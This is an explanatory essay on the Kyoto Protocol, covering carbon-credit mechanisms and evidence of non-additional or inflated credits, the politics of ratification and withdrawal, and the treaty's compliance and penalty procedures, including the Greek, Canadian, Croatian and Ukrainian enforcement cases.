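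Because no one can observe the baseline, a developer could overstate a project's benefit in two ways. It could claim credits for a project it would have carried out anyway, which fails the test of additionality. Or it could set the baseline too high for a project that did depend on the credits, which is known as overcrediting.

The developer chose and paid an accredited auditor to check its claims. Under a procedure called Track 1, the host government then approved the project and issued the credits according to its own rules. Under Track 2, a United Nations committee reviewed the project and the request for credits. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) report in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that 97 per cent of the credits came through Track 1.

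The host government also had to cancel one of its allowances for each credit it issued. This gave it a good reason to reject false claims, provided that its allowances were scarce. Suppose the country with 460 allowances has cut its emissions to exactly 460. If it issues ten credits for a project that achieves nothing, it has only 450 allowances left and must cut its emissions by another ten units. The country with 500 allowances and emissions of 350 can issue the same ten credits and still have 140 allowances to spare, so the buyer can emit ten more units without anyone having to emit less.

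Governments responded to this incentive. Nitric acid plants release nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, and several countries gave credits for destroying it. Morel and Shishlov point out that France, which had few allowances to spare, set strict baselines for these plants, while Ukraine, which had many, used the most lenient baseline it could.

Joint Implementation also gave Russia and Ukraine a way to sell part of their surplus allowances to companies. Normally only governments could trade these allowances, but European companies could use project credits in the EU's trading system. The two countries gained access to this much larger market by converting surplus allowances into credits. They issued more than 90 per cent of all Joint Implementation credits.

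### The Clean Development Mechanism

The Clean Development Mechanism paid for projects in developing countries, which had no emission limits and so no allowances to cancel. Each credit therefore let Annex B countries emit one more tonne. The project offset that tonne if it had cut emissions by the same amount, but otherwise world emissions could rise by a tonne, however strict the Annex B limits were.

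Because of this risk, the mechanism had more checks than Joint Implementation. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) describes them. A developer submitted a document setting out the project and why it was additional. The host country's government, an accredited auditor and the mechanism's executive board reviewed it in turn, and the board decided whether to register the project. Once the project was running, a third party verified what it had done, and the developer received credits to sell.

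For a wind farm or dam, the test of additionality was financial. If investors in a region normally required a return of 10 per cent a year, a wind farm that would earn 8 per cent from electricity alone and 11 per cent with credits would pass, because it seems investors would fund it only with the credits. One that would earn 12 per cent without credits would fail. But the developer supplied the estimates of wind, costs and prices, and officials had little means of verifying them. A small change in these estimates could lower the calculated return from 12 per cent to 8, allowing a project that should have failed to pass.

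| | Allowance trading | Joint Implementation | Clean Development Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's country | Has a limit | Has a limit | Has no limit |
| Who issues the units | Seller's government | Host government | United Nations |
| Who checks | Central log checks each transfer | Auditor, then host government or UN committee | Host government, auditor and UN board |
| Who gains from false claims | A government that understates its emissions | Developer and buyer, and a host with surplus allowances | Developer, buyer and host |

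By January 2014 the Clean Development Mechanism had 7,418 registered projects and had produced 1,419 million credits. Morel and Shishlov report that more than 90 per cent of the credits came from China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico, and under 2 per cent from Africa. The ten largest projects, all of which destroyed industrial gases, had earned 45 per cent of the credits.

### Factories that made more waste gas

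Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. They have little reason to destroy it unless regulations require it, so paying for its destruction looked like a clear case of an additional emissions cut.

Credits for destroying HFC-23 sold for far more than the destruction cost. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. At a price of €10, a factory could make at least €9 on each tonne-equivalent it produced and then destroyed. If factories could earn credits for extra waste gas, they had a reason to produce more of it.

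Michael Wara, a legal scholar, drew attention to these projects in 2007. Calel and colleagues think his work and later studies by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss are persuasive evidence that Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to produce more of the gas. The credits were worth much more to them than the refrigerant. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) compared periods when plants could and could not claim credits, and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not. The comparison is informative because it covers the same factories, although demand for refrigerant may also have changed between periods.

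The effect of this on the total number of credits is less certain. According to Carbon Pulse, a study by the research institute Resources for the Future also found that some plants had received far too many credits after increasing production in the years that set their baselines. But it found that others had received too few, and that the two errors may have cancelled out. Even a moderate error in either direction would matter, because 19 HFC-23 projects had earned more than 540 million credits, about a third of the mechanism's supply.

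The evidence from Russia is more one-sided. Schneider and Kollmuss studied Russian chemical plants that earned Joint Implementation credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another very strong greenhouse gas. They found a large increase in waste gas between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. One plant's waste rate for sulphur hexafluoride was 16.9 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent historically, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. The plants had earned 54 million credits, about 6 per cent of the Joint Implementation total at the time.

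### Projects already under way in Russia and Ukraine

Kollmuss and her co-authors also examined Joint Implementation as a whole, using a random sample of 60 projects that reflected its mix of countries, project types and sizes. They read each project's public documents to judge whether its claim to be additional was plausible. They looked at when work had started, what the developer said about profits and obstacles, and whether similar projects were already common.

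They judged the claims implausible for 43 per cent of the projects, which tended to be larger and accounted for 73 per cent of the credits in the sample. They found the claims for another 12 per cent of the credits questionable.

The largest project type, with 26 per cent of all credits, prevented fires in Ukrainian heaps of coal waste, mostly by extracting the remaining coal. Almost all these projects registered in 2012, at least four years after work had begun, so the credits are unlikely to have prompted the work. Their combined baselines implied that the projects had produced about 30 per cent of all Ukrainian coal, which the authors consider highly unrealistic. Vladyslav Zhezherin, one of the authors, told Climate Home News, in *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*, that the scheme "was like printing money".

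Russian oil companies earned credits for using gas that they would otherwise have burned off at the wells. Developers had begun most of these projects six to nine years before an auditor examined them. By contrast, researchers rated projects destroying nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants highly, because the plants gained nothing from them except credits and mostly used cautious baselines.

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that Joint Implementation may have allowed world emissions to be about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home. By March 2015 governments had issued almost 872 million credits. About three-quarters were unlikely to represent additional cuts, and 95 per cent came from countries with a significant surplus of allowances. These countries could cancel allowances without having to cut other emissions. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 600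 million tonnes.

The plausibility ratings are subjective, as the authors acknowledge, and rest on limited public documents. The estimate of 600 million tonnes depends on what buyers would have done without the credits. Some might have bought surplus allowances instead, with the same effect on the atmosphere. By the end of the first period, European companies had so many credits available that the price had fallen below $0.50, which suggests that some credits did not replace any cuts at the time. But the evidence that many projects were not additional does not depend on how buyers used the credits. The surplus itself was almost twenty times as large as the estimate, at 2.22 billion tonnes a year, or about 11 billion tonnes over five years.

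National results mostly fit the idea that surplus allowances encourage lax approval. The authors had significant concerns about more than 80 per cent of credits from Russia and Ukraine, but rated 97 per cent of Germany's highly. Poland is a partial exception, since it also had a large surplus but the authors rated 70 per cent of its credits highly. One likely reason is that EU rules excluded many of the more doubtful project types. Energy efficiency and renewable power projects in the EU usually could not register because the EU's trading system already covered their emissions.

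Auditors did little to correct the problem. They often missed obvious mistakes, and they faced no penalty for approving a bad project because the UN committee did not monitor their work under Track 1. The busiest auditor, Bureau Veritas, worked on projects that produced 78 per cent of the credits. In the sample, 77 per cent of the projects it approved made implausible claims, compared with 12 per cent for other auditors. This does not prove it was more lenient, because it may have worked on different kinds of projects. But developers could choose their auditor, and Bureau Veritas became more popular towards the end of the period, when Russia and Ukraine were rushing to issue credits.

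### Indian wind farms

Industrial gases were an unusual case, and regulators could exclude them once they noticed the problem. Calel and colleagues tested the Clean Development Mechanism on the kind of project it was meant to support, using data on 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013. Of these, 476 had registered for credits.

It is difficult to know whether developers would have built a wind farm without credits, so the authors looked for clear cases. They compared each registered farm with farms built in the same state and year without credits. If the registered farm was larger, in a windier place and closer to the electricity grid than one of these, it should have been more profitable even without credits. Since developers built the less profitable farm without credits, they would very probably have built the more profitable one too.

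In 2011, for example, a developer built a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi in Gujarat with support from offset credits. That year, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away at Surajbari without credits, even though it was likely to produce about 5 per cent less power per megawatt and was three miles farther from a substation.

Such a comparison was possible for 257 of the 476 registered farms. These farms received 52 per cent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. If companies in countries with emission limits used all of these farms' credits, world emissions would be 28 million tonnes higher. The share of unnecessary credits could be larger, since the method misses farms that would have been built without credits but have no clearly worse neighbour. A lottery among wind farms would have given fewer credits to the 257 farms than the mechanism's officials did.

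The method cannot account for everything that affects profits. A small wind farm's owner might have had cheap land, or wanted electricity for a nearby factory. The result held in many narrower comparisons, such as among farms in the same village or with the same turbine manufacturer. An unmeasured advantage could overturn it only by matching almost perfectly both which farms needed credits and which ones officials chose. Registered farms could still have helped by encouraging others to build. But to make up for the credits given to farms that didn't need them, the other registered farms would have had to reduce emissions by 2.12 tonnes for every tonne credited.

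Calel and colleagues blame the institutions more than individual fraud. Indian authorities wanted the projects that would contribute most to development, so they favoured large wind farms in good locations, which needed help least. The executive board had limited resources and faced political pressure, so it could not examine every application independently. Calel and colleagues extrapolate their result to the whole mechanism and estimate 6.1 billion tonnes of unjustified credits. That estimate is much weaker than the Indian result, because it depends on dams, landfills and chemical plants in dozens of countries being similar to Indian wind farms.

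According to VoxDev, a website about development economics, offset trading under both the Paris Agreement and new schemes in China and India follows rules similar to those of Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism.

### The case for trading

Trading can also save money without any false claims. The IPCC cites a model by Christoph Böhringer and Andreas Löschel that estimates what Kyoto would cost its members in 2010 without the United States. The cost would be 0.08 per cent of their combined GDP if each country made all its cuts at home, but would fall to 0.03 per cent if they traded with one another. Canada would pay 0.1 per cent of its GDP and Japan 0.05 per cent, while Russia and its neighbours would gain 0.4 per cent. The model assumes that no one uses the surplus, so the savings come from making cuts where they are cheapest.

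Actual prices don't show whether a country saved money this way or by buying a credit that represents no real cut in emissions. Both lower the cost of compliance, but the worthless credit leaves more greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. The two can compete, as in Zhang's model, where developing countries earned the most from selling credits when the rules excluded surplus allowances, because buyers would otherwise have chosen the surplus over new projects.

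Trading also made the limits politically easier to accept for countries that expected high costs, and it gave the post-communist countries something to sell. By the end of 2013, Eastern European countries had net exports of about 800 million allowances and 630 million Joint Implementation credits, which Morel and Shishlov think brought in a few billion euros. These sales worked as a side payment. Cash would have done less damage to the climate, because an allowance also permits someone to emit a tonne. But governments would have had to ask their voters to pay Russia directly, and it is doubtful that many would have agreed. The prospect of sales may have made Russia's ratification easier, though it was not the only inducement.

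Catherine Leining, a climate policy researcher in New Zealand, argues in *Getting to the root of the problem with ERUs* that weak national targets played the fundamental role in the results of Joint Implementation, and that critics should not blame trading. She is largely right about Russia and Ukraine. With tighter limits, they would have had to make a real cut of their own for every false credit they issued. Tighter limits would not have solved the problem in India, which had no limit. They would have increased Annex B countries' demand for Indian credits, making it more important that officials could tell which wind farms needed the money.

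## Who joined, who stayed out and who left

Only members could sell surplus allowances or offset credits, which gave some countries a reason to join Kyoto. Others expected mostly costs, but the treaty could take effect only if enough governments ratified it.

### The entry-into-force rule

Under Article 25 of the Protocol, as reproduced in the United Nations *Treaty Series*, the treaty would enter into force 90 days after countries met two conditions. At least 55 parties to the 1992 Framework Convention had to ratify it, and the Annex I countries among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Any party to the Convention counted towards the first condition, so Fiji, which ratified in September 1998, counted as much as Germany.

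Secondary accounts often misstate this rule. Morel and Shishlov write that 55 Annex B countries had to ratify, although Annex B has fewer than forty entries. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) refers to greenhouse-gas emissions, but the rule counted only carbon dioxide.

UNFCCC (1997) published the emission shares for this calculation in its record of the Kyoto conference, using reports that 34 countries had submitted by the day governments adopted the treaty. Ukraine was not among them, so its ratification in April 2004 raised the number of ratifying countries but not the share of emissions counted.

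| | Share of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions, 1990 | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | Never |
| The 15 EU members | 24.2% | May 2002 |
| Russia | 17.4% | November 2004 |
| Japan | 8.5% | June 2002 |
| Canada | 3.3% | December 2002 |
| Australia | 2.1% | December 2007 |
| Others | 8.3% | Mostly 2001–2003 |

Without the United States, the remaining countries had 63.9 per cent, only 8.9 points more than the treaty needed to take effect. A Russian refusal would have left 46.5 per cent. Japan and Canada together had almost 12 points and could have stopped the treaty if both had refused, which helps explain why other governments gave them such generous forest credits in 2001. Australia then stayed out until 2007, which meant the treaty could not take effect without Japan either.

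By November 2004 more than 120 parties had ratified, but the Annex I countries among them accounted for only about 44 per cent of Annex I emissions. Russia's ratification, deposited on 18 November, raised the share to about 62 per cent, and the treaty entered into force 90 days later, on 16 February 2005. Under the entry-into-force rule, the last countries whose ratification was needed could demand more in return for joining.

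### The United States

The US Senate stated its terms before the Kyoto conference began. A treaty of this kind binds the United States only if two-thirds of the Senate approve it. On 25 July 1997 senators passed a resolution on the climate negotiations by 95 votes to none, with five not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The resolution's lead sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal-mining state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

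In the 1997 Byrd–Hagel resolution (*S. Res. 98*), the U.S. Senate opposed any agreement that would set new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period, and any agreement that would seriously harm the U.S. economy. The resolution was not binding, but in it the Senate warned that a treaty that didn't meet these conditions would fail.

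The Senate's condition required developing countries to "limit or reduce" emissions, but did not demand equal treatment. A cap that allowed for some growth would have met that wording. But the Berlin Mandate of 1995 had already ruled out any new commitments for these countries, so negotiators could not satisfy the Senate without reopening the mandate. The Clinton administration had endorsed the principle that industrialised countries should act first, and Barrett notes that Europe did not want to relax it either.

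Senators feared for American competitiveness. Byrd spoke of "capital flight and a loss of jobs", and the Senate predicted in the resolution that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of the OECD as early as 2015. In 1998 the Clinton administration estimated that the most expensive ton of cuts needed would cost between $14 and $23, assuming that every country took part and made its cuts where they were cheapest. Barrett thought the cost could be ten times as high in practice.

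The American target was also harder to meet than it looked. By 2005 US emissions were 16.3 per cent above the 1990 level, 23 percentage points over the target of −7 per cent. The 15 EU members as a group were only 6.5 points over theirs, according to figures Barrett collected.

Clinton signed the Protocol in 1998 but said he would not send it to the Senate without "meaningful participation from key developing countries". Some senators had asked for the treaty straight after Kyoto so they could reject it. George W. Bush criticised it in his 2000 election campaign and announced in March 2001 that the United States would not carry it out (The National, 2022).

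The theory of free-riding predicts this refusal, since the treaty had no trade restrictions or other penalties for countries that stayed out. Morel and Shishlov calculate that the countries that originally accepted limits produced 39 per cent of world emissions in 2010. Without the United States and, later, Canada, the limits covered only 24 per cent.

### Russia

Russia took seven years to ratify the protocol, even though it did not have to cut its emissions and had surplus allowances to sell. Henry and Sundstrom, two political scientists who interviewed 14 people in Moscow and Washington, try to explain the delay.

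A dispute about economic growth caused part of the delay. Andrei Illarionov, President Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, argued that Russia's output would probably double within a decade and push emissions above the 1990 level. He calculated that the limit would hold growth to 1.25 per cent a year. Economists at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, replied that even if output doubled by 2012, emissions would reach only 86 per cent of the limit, because Russia was using less carbon for each unit of output. Russia's emissions did stay below the limit.

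Russia also had a reason to wait for a better offer. The American refusal to ratify made Russia's ratification essential but less profitable. In 2001, estimates of what Russia could earn from selling allowances ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. By 2004, with the largest expected buyer gone, a consultancy put the figure at between $150 million and $2 billion.

On 21 May 2004, the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reports that the EU dropped its demand that Russia raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels. According to European Sources Online, Russia also gained time to open its telecoms market and to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for crossing its airspace. "The EU has met us halfway," Putin told reporters, according to the German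 broadcaster DW, and he promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it that November.

Putin said the two issues were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*, and neither side formally acknowledged a bargain. But Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense, told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU gave way on gas prices.

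Henry and Sundstrom conclude that trade concessions and Putin's wish to present Russia as a cooperative partner mattered more to Russia's decision to ratify than any benefit from the treaty itself. They doubt that concern for Russia's image was enough on its own, because Putin could have ratified much earlier for that reason. After six years of trade talks, the EU might have made some of these concessions anyway. Still, the timing and Golub's account make a bargain likely. If there was one, the concessions were a side payment that brought the treaty into force.

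### Canada

Canada ratified the protocol in December 2002, 21 months after the United States, its largest trading partner, had pulled out. Its target was 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2005 its emissions were 25.3 per cent above that level. Barrett reports that the government that ratified the treaty did not adopt the policies needed to meet the target. That government predicted that by 2010 emissions would exceed the target by 45 per cent. The next government gave up on the target and hoped only that emissions would peak in about 2010.

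Article 27 allows a party to withdraw by written notice once the treaty has bound it for three years. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice arrives, or later if the country prefers. Canada could therefore have given notice from February 2008, just after the first commitment period began. It did so in December 2011 and ceased to be a party on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended. By leaving, it avoided the penalty for missing its target.

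Instead of withdrawing, Canada could have bought surplus allowances from Russia or Ukraine, but the government would have had to defend spending public money on them. Loosening its target would have required an amendment, which takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties accept it, whereas Canada could withdraw without anyone else's consent.

In 1998 Barrett asked what would stop a party from leaving in ten years if it found the costs too steep. He warned that governments could foresee such departures, which would give them less reason to spend money on cutting emissions now. Canada's withdrawal confirms that leaving was easy, but it is weaker evidence that the prospect of departures discouraged cuts. No other country with an emissions limit withdrew, and it is hard to know whether any country cut less because it expected others to leave.

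### China and India

India ratified on 26 August 2002 and China four days later. Neither had an emission limit, and both could earn money by hosting Clean Development Mechanism projects. Their ratification therefore does not show that Kyoto could attract countries that expected to make sacrifices.

Emission figures supported the exemption that developing countries had argued for in Berlin. In 1990 the United States emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, and China about 2 tonnes. Michael Grubb, a climate policy researcher at University College London, told The National that developing countries' emissions were still fairly small when negotiations began. A strict limit on their emissions would have made it harder for hundreds of millions of poor people to get electricity, while the average American went on emitting many times as much as they did.

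These arguments justify a delay better than they justify a permanent exemption, and the Protocol set no date or income level at which a country should accept a limit. The exempt group included Mexico and South Korea, which had already joined the OECD. Under Article 21, governments could change a country's entry in Annex B only with its written consent, so the other members could not give China a limit however much it emitted.

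China's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from 3.57 billion tonnes in 1997 to 5.88 billion in 2005. The increase equalled more than half of the EU's total emissions that year. China overtook the United States in 2006, and its emissions reached about 11.5 billion tonnes by 2021.

A limit that left room for growth might have been a fair compromise, but it would have been hard to set. If negotiators had underestimated growth, the limit would have held back development, and if they had overestimated it, China would have received surplus allowances, as Russia did. China and India also had reason to worry that any limit they accepted would tighten in later rounds.

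### The second commitment period

Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties to the Protocol but declined to accept emissions limits for 2013 to 2020. Japan objected to another round of limits that would bind neither the United States nor China. The EU's trade concessions may have secured Russia's ratification, but they did not commit Russia to a second target. The new limits applied mainly to the EU, some other European countries and Australia, and covered about 15 per cent of world emissions, according to estimates at the time.

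Participation had fallen so far that the second period could not have begun under the original 55 per cent rule. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and New Zealand, which had no targets for that period, had together produced about 66 per cent of the 1990 Annex I carbon dioxide emissions counted under Article 25.

Governments adopted the new limits in the Doha Amendment of 2012, to which Article 20 applied instead. Under this rule, an amendment takes effect 90 days after three-quarters of the parties have accepted it, regardless of their emissions. Most of the 144 acceptances needed therefore had to come from countries without limits, which had little reason to hurry. The 144th arrived on 2 October 2020, nearly eight years after the Doha conference, and the amendment entered into force on 31 December, the day the second period ended.

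Countries with new limits were filing their accounts more than three years before the limits had legal force. UNFCCC's *annual compilation and accounting report annex b parties 2017* (2017) covers 38 parties' reports for the second period. The governments still taking part were mostly those already willing to limit emissions, so the lack of a legal obligation may have mattered less to them than it would have to Canada or Japan.

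### Could a different treaty have included the United States?

One explanation for the American refusal is that the treaty was badly designed. Before the conference, senators objected to the exemption for developing countries, but negotiators kept it. The resolution's sponsors ranged from liberal Democrats such as Carl Levin and Barbara Mikulski to conservative Republicans such as Jesse Helms and James Inhofe. General hostility to climate policy cannot easily explain such broad support.

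But the Senate might have rejected any treaty with serious limits. Senators risked little by voting for a non-binding resolution, and its two conditions allowed people with different aims to support it. Some may have wanted developing countries to do more, while others could have used the condition about economic harm to oppose almost any limit. Byrd said the resolution would strengthen the American negotiators, so some of the support may have been tactical. Grubb recalls that Republicans objected to the size of the American target as well as to the exemption. The United States later left the Paris Agreement, even though that agreement asks every country for a pledge.

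The exemption probably does more to explain why the vote was unanimous than why the treaty could not pass. Opponents needed only 34 votes to block ratification, and they might have found them even if China and India had accepted limits. China and India would not have accepted limits in 1997 anyway, so there may have been no targets that both they and the Senate would accept.

Domestic support for joining a treaty also depends on what a country loses by staying out, and under Kyoto the United States lost very little. If other countries had taxed American imports for the emissions from making them, some American exporters would have had a reason to lobby for ratification. The EU could offer Russia help with joining the WTO, but the United States was already a member, and it is hard to think of a comparable reward. Removing the exemption would have taken away the opponents' best argument, but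 probably would not have been enough unless the United States also had more to lose by staying out.

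## Reporting, review and penalties under Kyoto

Kyoto required each member country with an emissions limit to report its emissions every year and let foreign experts check the figures. A committee could penalize a country for poor emissions accounting or for exceeding its limit. In 2008 Greece became the first country to lose its emissions trading rights as a penalty.

### How Greece lost the right to trade

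Kyoto required every Annex B country to maintain a national system, meaning the offices, staff and procedures that produce its annual inventory of greenhouse gases. Governments estimate most emissions rather than measuring them directly, for example by multiplying the tonnes of coal that power stations burned by the carbon dioxide a typical tonne releases. The inventory for 2005 was due on 15 April 2007, more than 15 months after the year ended.

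A team of foreign experts then reviewed the inventory. They checked the government's data and methods but took no measurements of their own. If the government did not correct a fault, the team could list it as a "question of implementation", which went to Kyoto's Compliance Committee. Governments could also raise questions about one another.

The committee's 20 members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) places ten in a facilitative branch, which gives advice and can help arrange financial or technical aid, and ten in an enforcement branch, which decides whether a country has broken the rules and applies the penalties. If the enforcement branch cannot reach consensus, a decision needs three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of members from Annex I countries and a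 majority from other countries, so neither group can punish a country without majority support from the other.

Greece's trouble began with a change of staff in the first half of 2007, when the environment ministry took over the technical work on the inventory from a contractor. By early 2008 it had given part of the work to a different contractor. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) reports that the reviewers were worried because they could not tell who was responsible for what, had no information on how the old team had passed on its knowledge, and had been unable to meet the new staff. The inventory due in April 2007 had also arrived seven months late.

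The committee received the question on 31 December 2007. The enforcement branch heard Greece's case in Bonn in early March and reached a preliminary finding against it the day after the hearing ended. Greece sent a further defence and delivered its 2008 inventory on time. The branch replied that on-time delivery alone did not show that the system met the guidelines, and on 17 April it confirmed its finding by eight votes to one. The process took about 15 weeks.

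The branch declared Greece non-compliant, told it to submit a repair plan within three months, and suspended it from allowance trading, Joint Implementation and the Clean Development Mechanism. The case did not address whether Greece was emitting too much. Greece sent a plan in July, which the branch judged insufficient in October. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*, Greece then revised the plan, and the branch restored its trading rights on 13 November.

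### The penalty for exceeding a limit

The enforcement branch could rule on a country's emissions only after the commitment period had ended and experts had reviewed the final year's inventory. Even then, a country that was over its limit had another 100 days to buy units. If it was still short, the rules required the branch to do the following:

- deduct 1.3 times the excess from the country's allowances for the next period
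- demand a plan, within three months, for meeting the next limit
- suspend the country's right to sell allowances, though it could go on buying them

A country that exceeds its limit by 100 million tonnes loses 130 million allowances in the next period. If the deduction comes five years later, the extra 30 million is equivalent to interest of about 5.4 per cent a year. A government would prefer the penalty to an immediate cut only if it expected the cost of cutting a tonne to fall by more than 23 per cent in the meantime. The penalty looks well designed, provided that the country gives up the allowances.

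But a country must consent to its next limit. Suppose this country would have accepted a limit of 950 million tonnes for the second period. With the deduction, it could emit only 820 million. If it holds out for 1,080 million, the deduction brings it back to 950 million, and it has lost nothing. Barrett calls this a "phantom" penalty. The other countries could refuse the looser limit, but this country could then decline any limit, as Japan, Russia and New Zealand later did for other reasons.

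A country could also accept the stricter limit and miss it again. If it emitted 950 million tonnes when it was allowed 820 million, it would be 130 million over. At the same rate, it would owe 169 million in the third period and, if it put off the cuts again, 220 million in the fourth. The debt would keep growing, but the rules set no final date by which the country had to make up the excess. They fixed the rate of 1.3 only for excess emissions in the first period and left later rates to an amendment. Because governments never agreed on limits for a third period, a country that exceeded its second limit had no future allowances to lose.

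Barrett's underlying objection is that a country has to impose the penalty on itself. If a country was unwilling to cut its emissions by the original 100 million tonnes, it is hard to see why it would cut them by 130 million after failing the first time.

### Article 18 and the suspension of sales

The penalty also had a legal weakness. Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences. An amendment binds only the countries that have accepted it, so a government that expected to miss its limit could decline to accept one.

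Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment on compliance in 2005. The other governments adopted the compliance rules by an ordinary decision at their Montreal meeting and agreed to consider an amendment later, aiming to settle the matter by December 2007. They still had not adopted an amendment when Barrett wrote in 2008, so he regarded the penalties as non-binding.

Suspension is harder for an offender to avoid, because other countries can stop trading with it whether or not it agrees. Barrett, drawing on a 2007 paper by Steffen Kallbekken and Jon Hovi, doubts that they would always want to. Suspending a large seller of allowances would raise the price for every buyer, while suspending a large buyer would lower the price every seller received. Some law-abiding countries would gain from the punishment and others would lose, so it could divide them.

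This objection is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the ten members of the enforcement branch made the decision, not the governments that traded allowances, and the rules required them to suspend a country once they had found a breach. Political pressure could still have prevented a suspension, since an even split among the Annex I members was enough to block a decision.

The suspension for exceeding an emissions limit barred a country only from selling allowances, and a country still short of allowances after 100 extra days of buying would rarely have any to sell. Greece's suspension, for a poor emissions inventory, covered all three trading mechanisms. A country therefore risked a wider loss of trading rights for a poor inventory than for excess emissions.

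### The International Court of Justice

Kyoto's emissions limits were legally binding even though the penalties for missing them were weak. In its July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that missing a limit may be a wrongful act and that the ordinary rules of state responsibility apply to breaches of the climate treaties. Under these rules, a state that breaches an obligation must end the breach and, if it caused harm, make reparation.

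Kyoto's own rules are consistent with this view. Under them, the compliance procedure does not affect Article 19 of the Protocol, which covers how parties settle disputes, so a country that had been through the procedure could still face a claim from another.

The opinion probably has little practical effect on Kyoto. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and one state can usually take another to the Court only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. A state seeking compensation would have to connect its own losses to one country's excess emissions, which are a tiny part of the global total. Almost every country formally met its limit, so there are few breaches to bring claims over. The opinion matters more for future agreements, because governments cannot assume that a treaty's own penalties are the only legal consequence of breaking it.

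### The enforcement branch's cases

UNFCCC lists twelve cases before the enforcement branch, involving eleven countries. Eight of them show what kinds of fault the branch dealt with.

| Country | Fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Inventory system disrupted by changes of staff | Suspended April 2008, restored November 2008 |
| Canada | Registry not ready | Branch dropped the case in June 2008 |
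| Croatia | Too many allowances claimed | Found non-compliant November 2009, restored February 2012 |
| Bulgaria | Inventory system | Found non-compliant June 2010, restored February 2011 |
| Romania | Inventory system | Found non-compliant August 2011 |
| Ukraine | Inventory system | Found non-compliant October 2011 |
| Lithuania | Inventory system and reporting | Case opened September 2011 |
| Ukraine | Late final report, too few units retired | Found non-compliant September 2016, resolved September 2017 |

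The other four cases concerned Slovakia, Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein. UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) reports that the branch resolved its last outstanding question in September 2025. The committee decided that month to meet again only if necessary, according to Africa Eco News' *COP30* (2025).

Canada's case was about the electronic registry it was required to have for holding its allowances. Reviewers found that Canada had not set one up when they visited, and had not connected one to the central transaction log when they published their report in April 2008. Canada blamed its procurement procedures, which it had started only in July 2007. An independent assessor approved the registry in a report published on 12 June 2008, two days before the hearing, and the branch dropped the case on 15 June.

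Canada then objected to a sentence in the decision saying it had been non-compliant in April. It argued that the branch could rule only on whether a country "is" in breach, not "was", and asked for the sentence to be deleted. The branch considered the case closed and printed Canada's complaint as an annex to the committee's annual report. The government evidently cared about a formal record of non-compliance, even one without a penalty. But its emissions were by then far above its limit, and the branch could not act on that until the period was over.

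Croatia's was the only one of the eight disputes about how much a country could emit. Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, relying on a decision governments had made under the 1992 Framework Convention. The reviewers said this decision did not apply to Kyoto, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*. Croatia's target was 5 per cent below the base year, so the addition would have given it about 16.6 million extra allowances over five years.

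Croatia refused to submit a repair plan and appealed to the conference of Kyoto's parties. The rules allow a country to appeal only on the ground that it was denied a fair procedure, and the conference can override the branch only by a three-quarters majority. Governments began discussing the appeal in 2010 but did not finish, and the branch's decision stood in the meantime. Croatia withdrew the appeal in August 2011 and later accepted the reviewers' figures. The branch restored its trading rights in February 2012.

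Ukraine's second case came closest to a ruling on excess emissions. At the end of the first period, each country had to retire enough units to cover its emissions, which meant nobody could use those units again. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol II*, Ukraine sent in its final report late, with figures that did not match the central log, and had not retired enough units.

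Ukraine very likely had enough allowances, since its emissions in 2005 were less than half their 1990 level. The branch treated the case as a breach of the accounting rules and asked for a plan, which Ukraine supplied in December 2016. Ukraine corrected its report in July 2017, and the branch closed the case that September, almost five years after the first commitment period ended.

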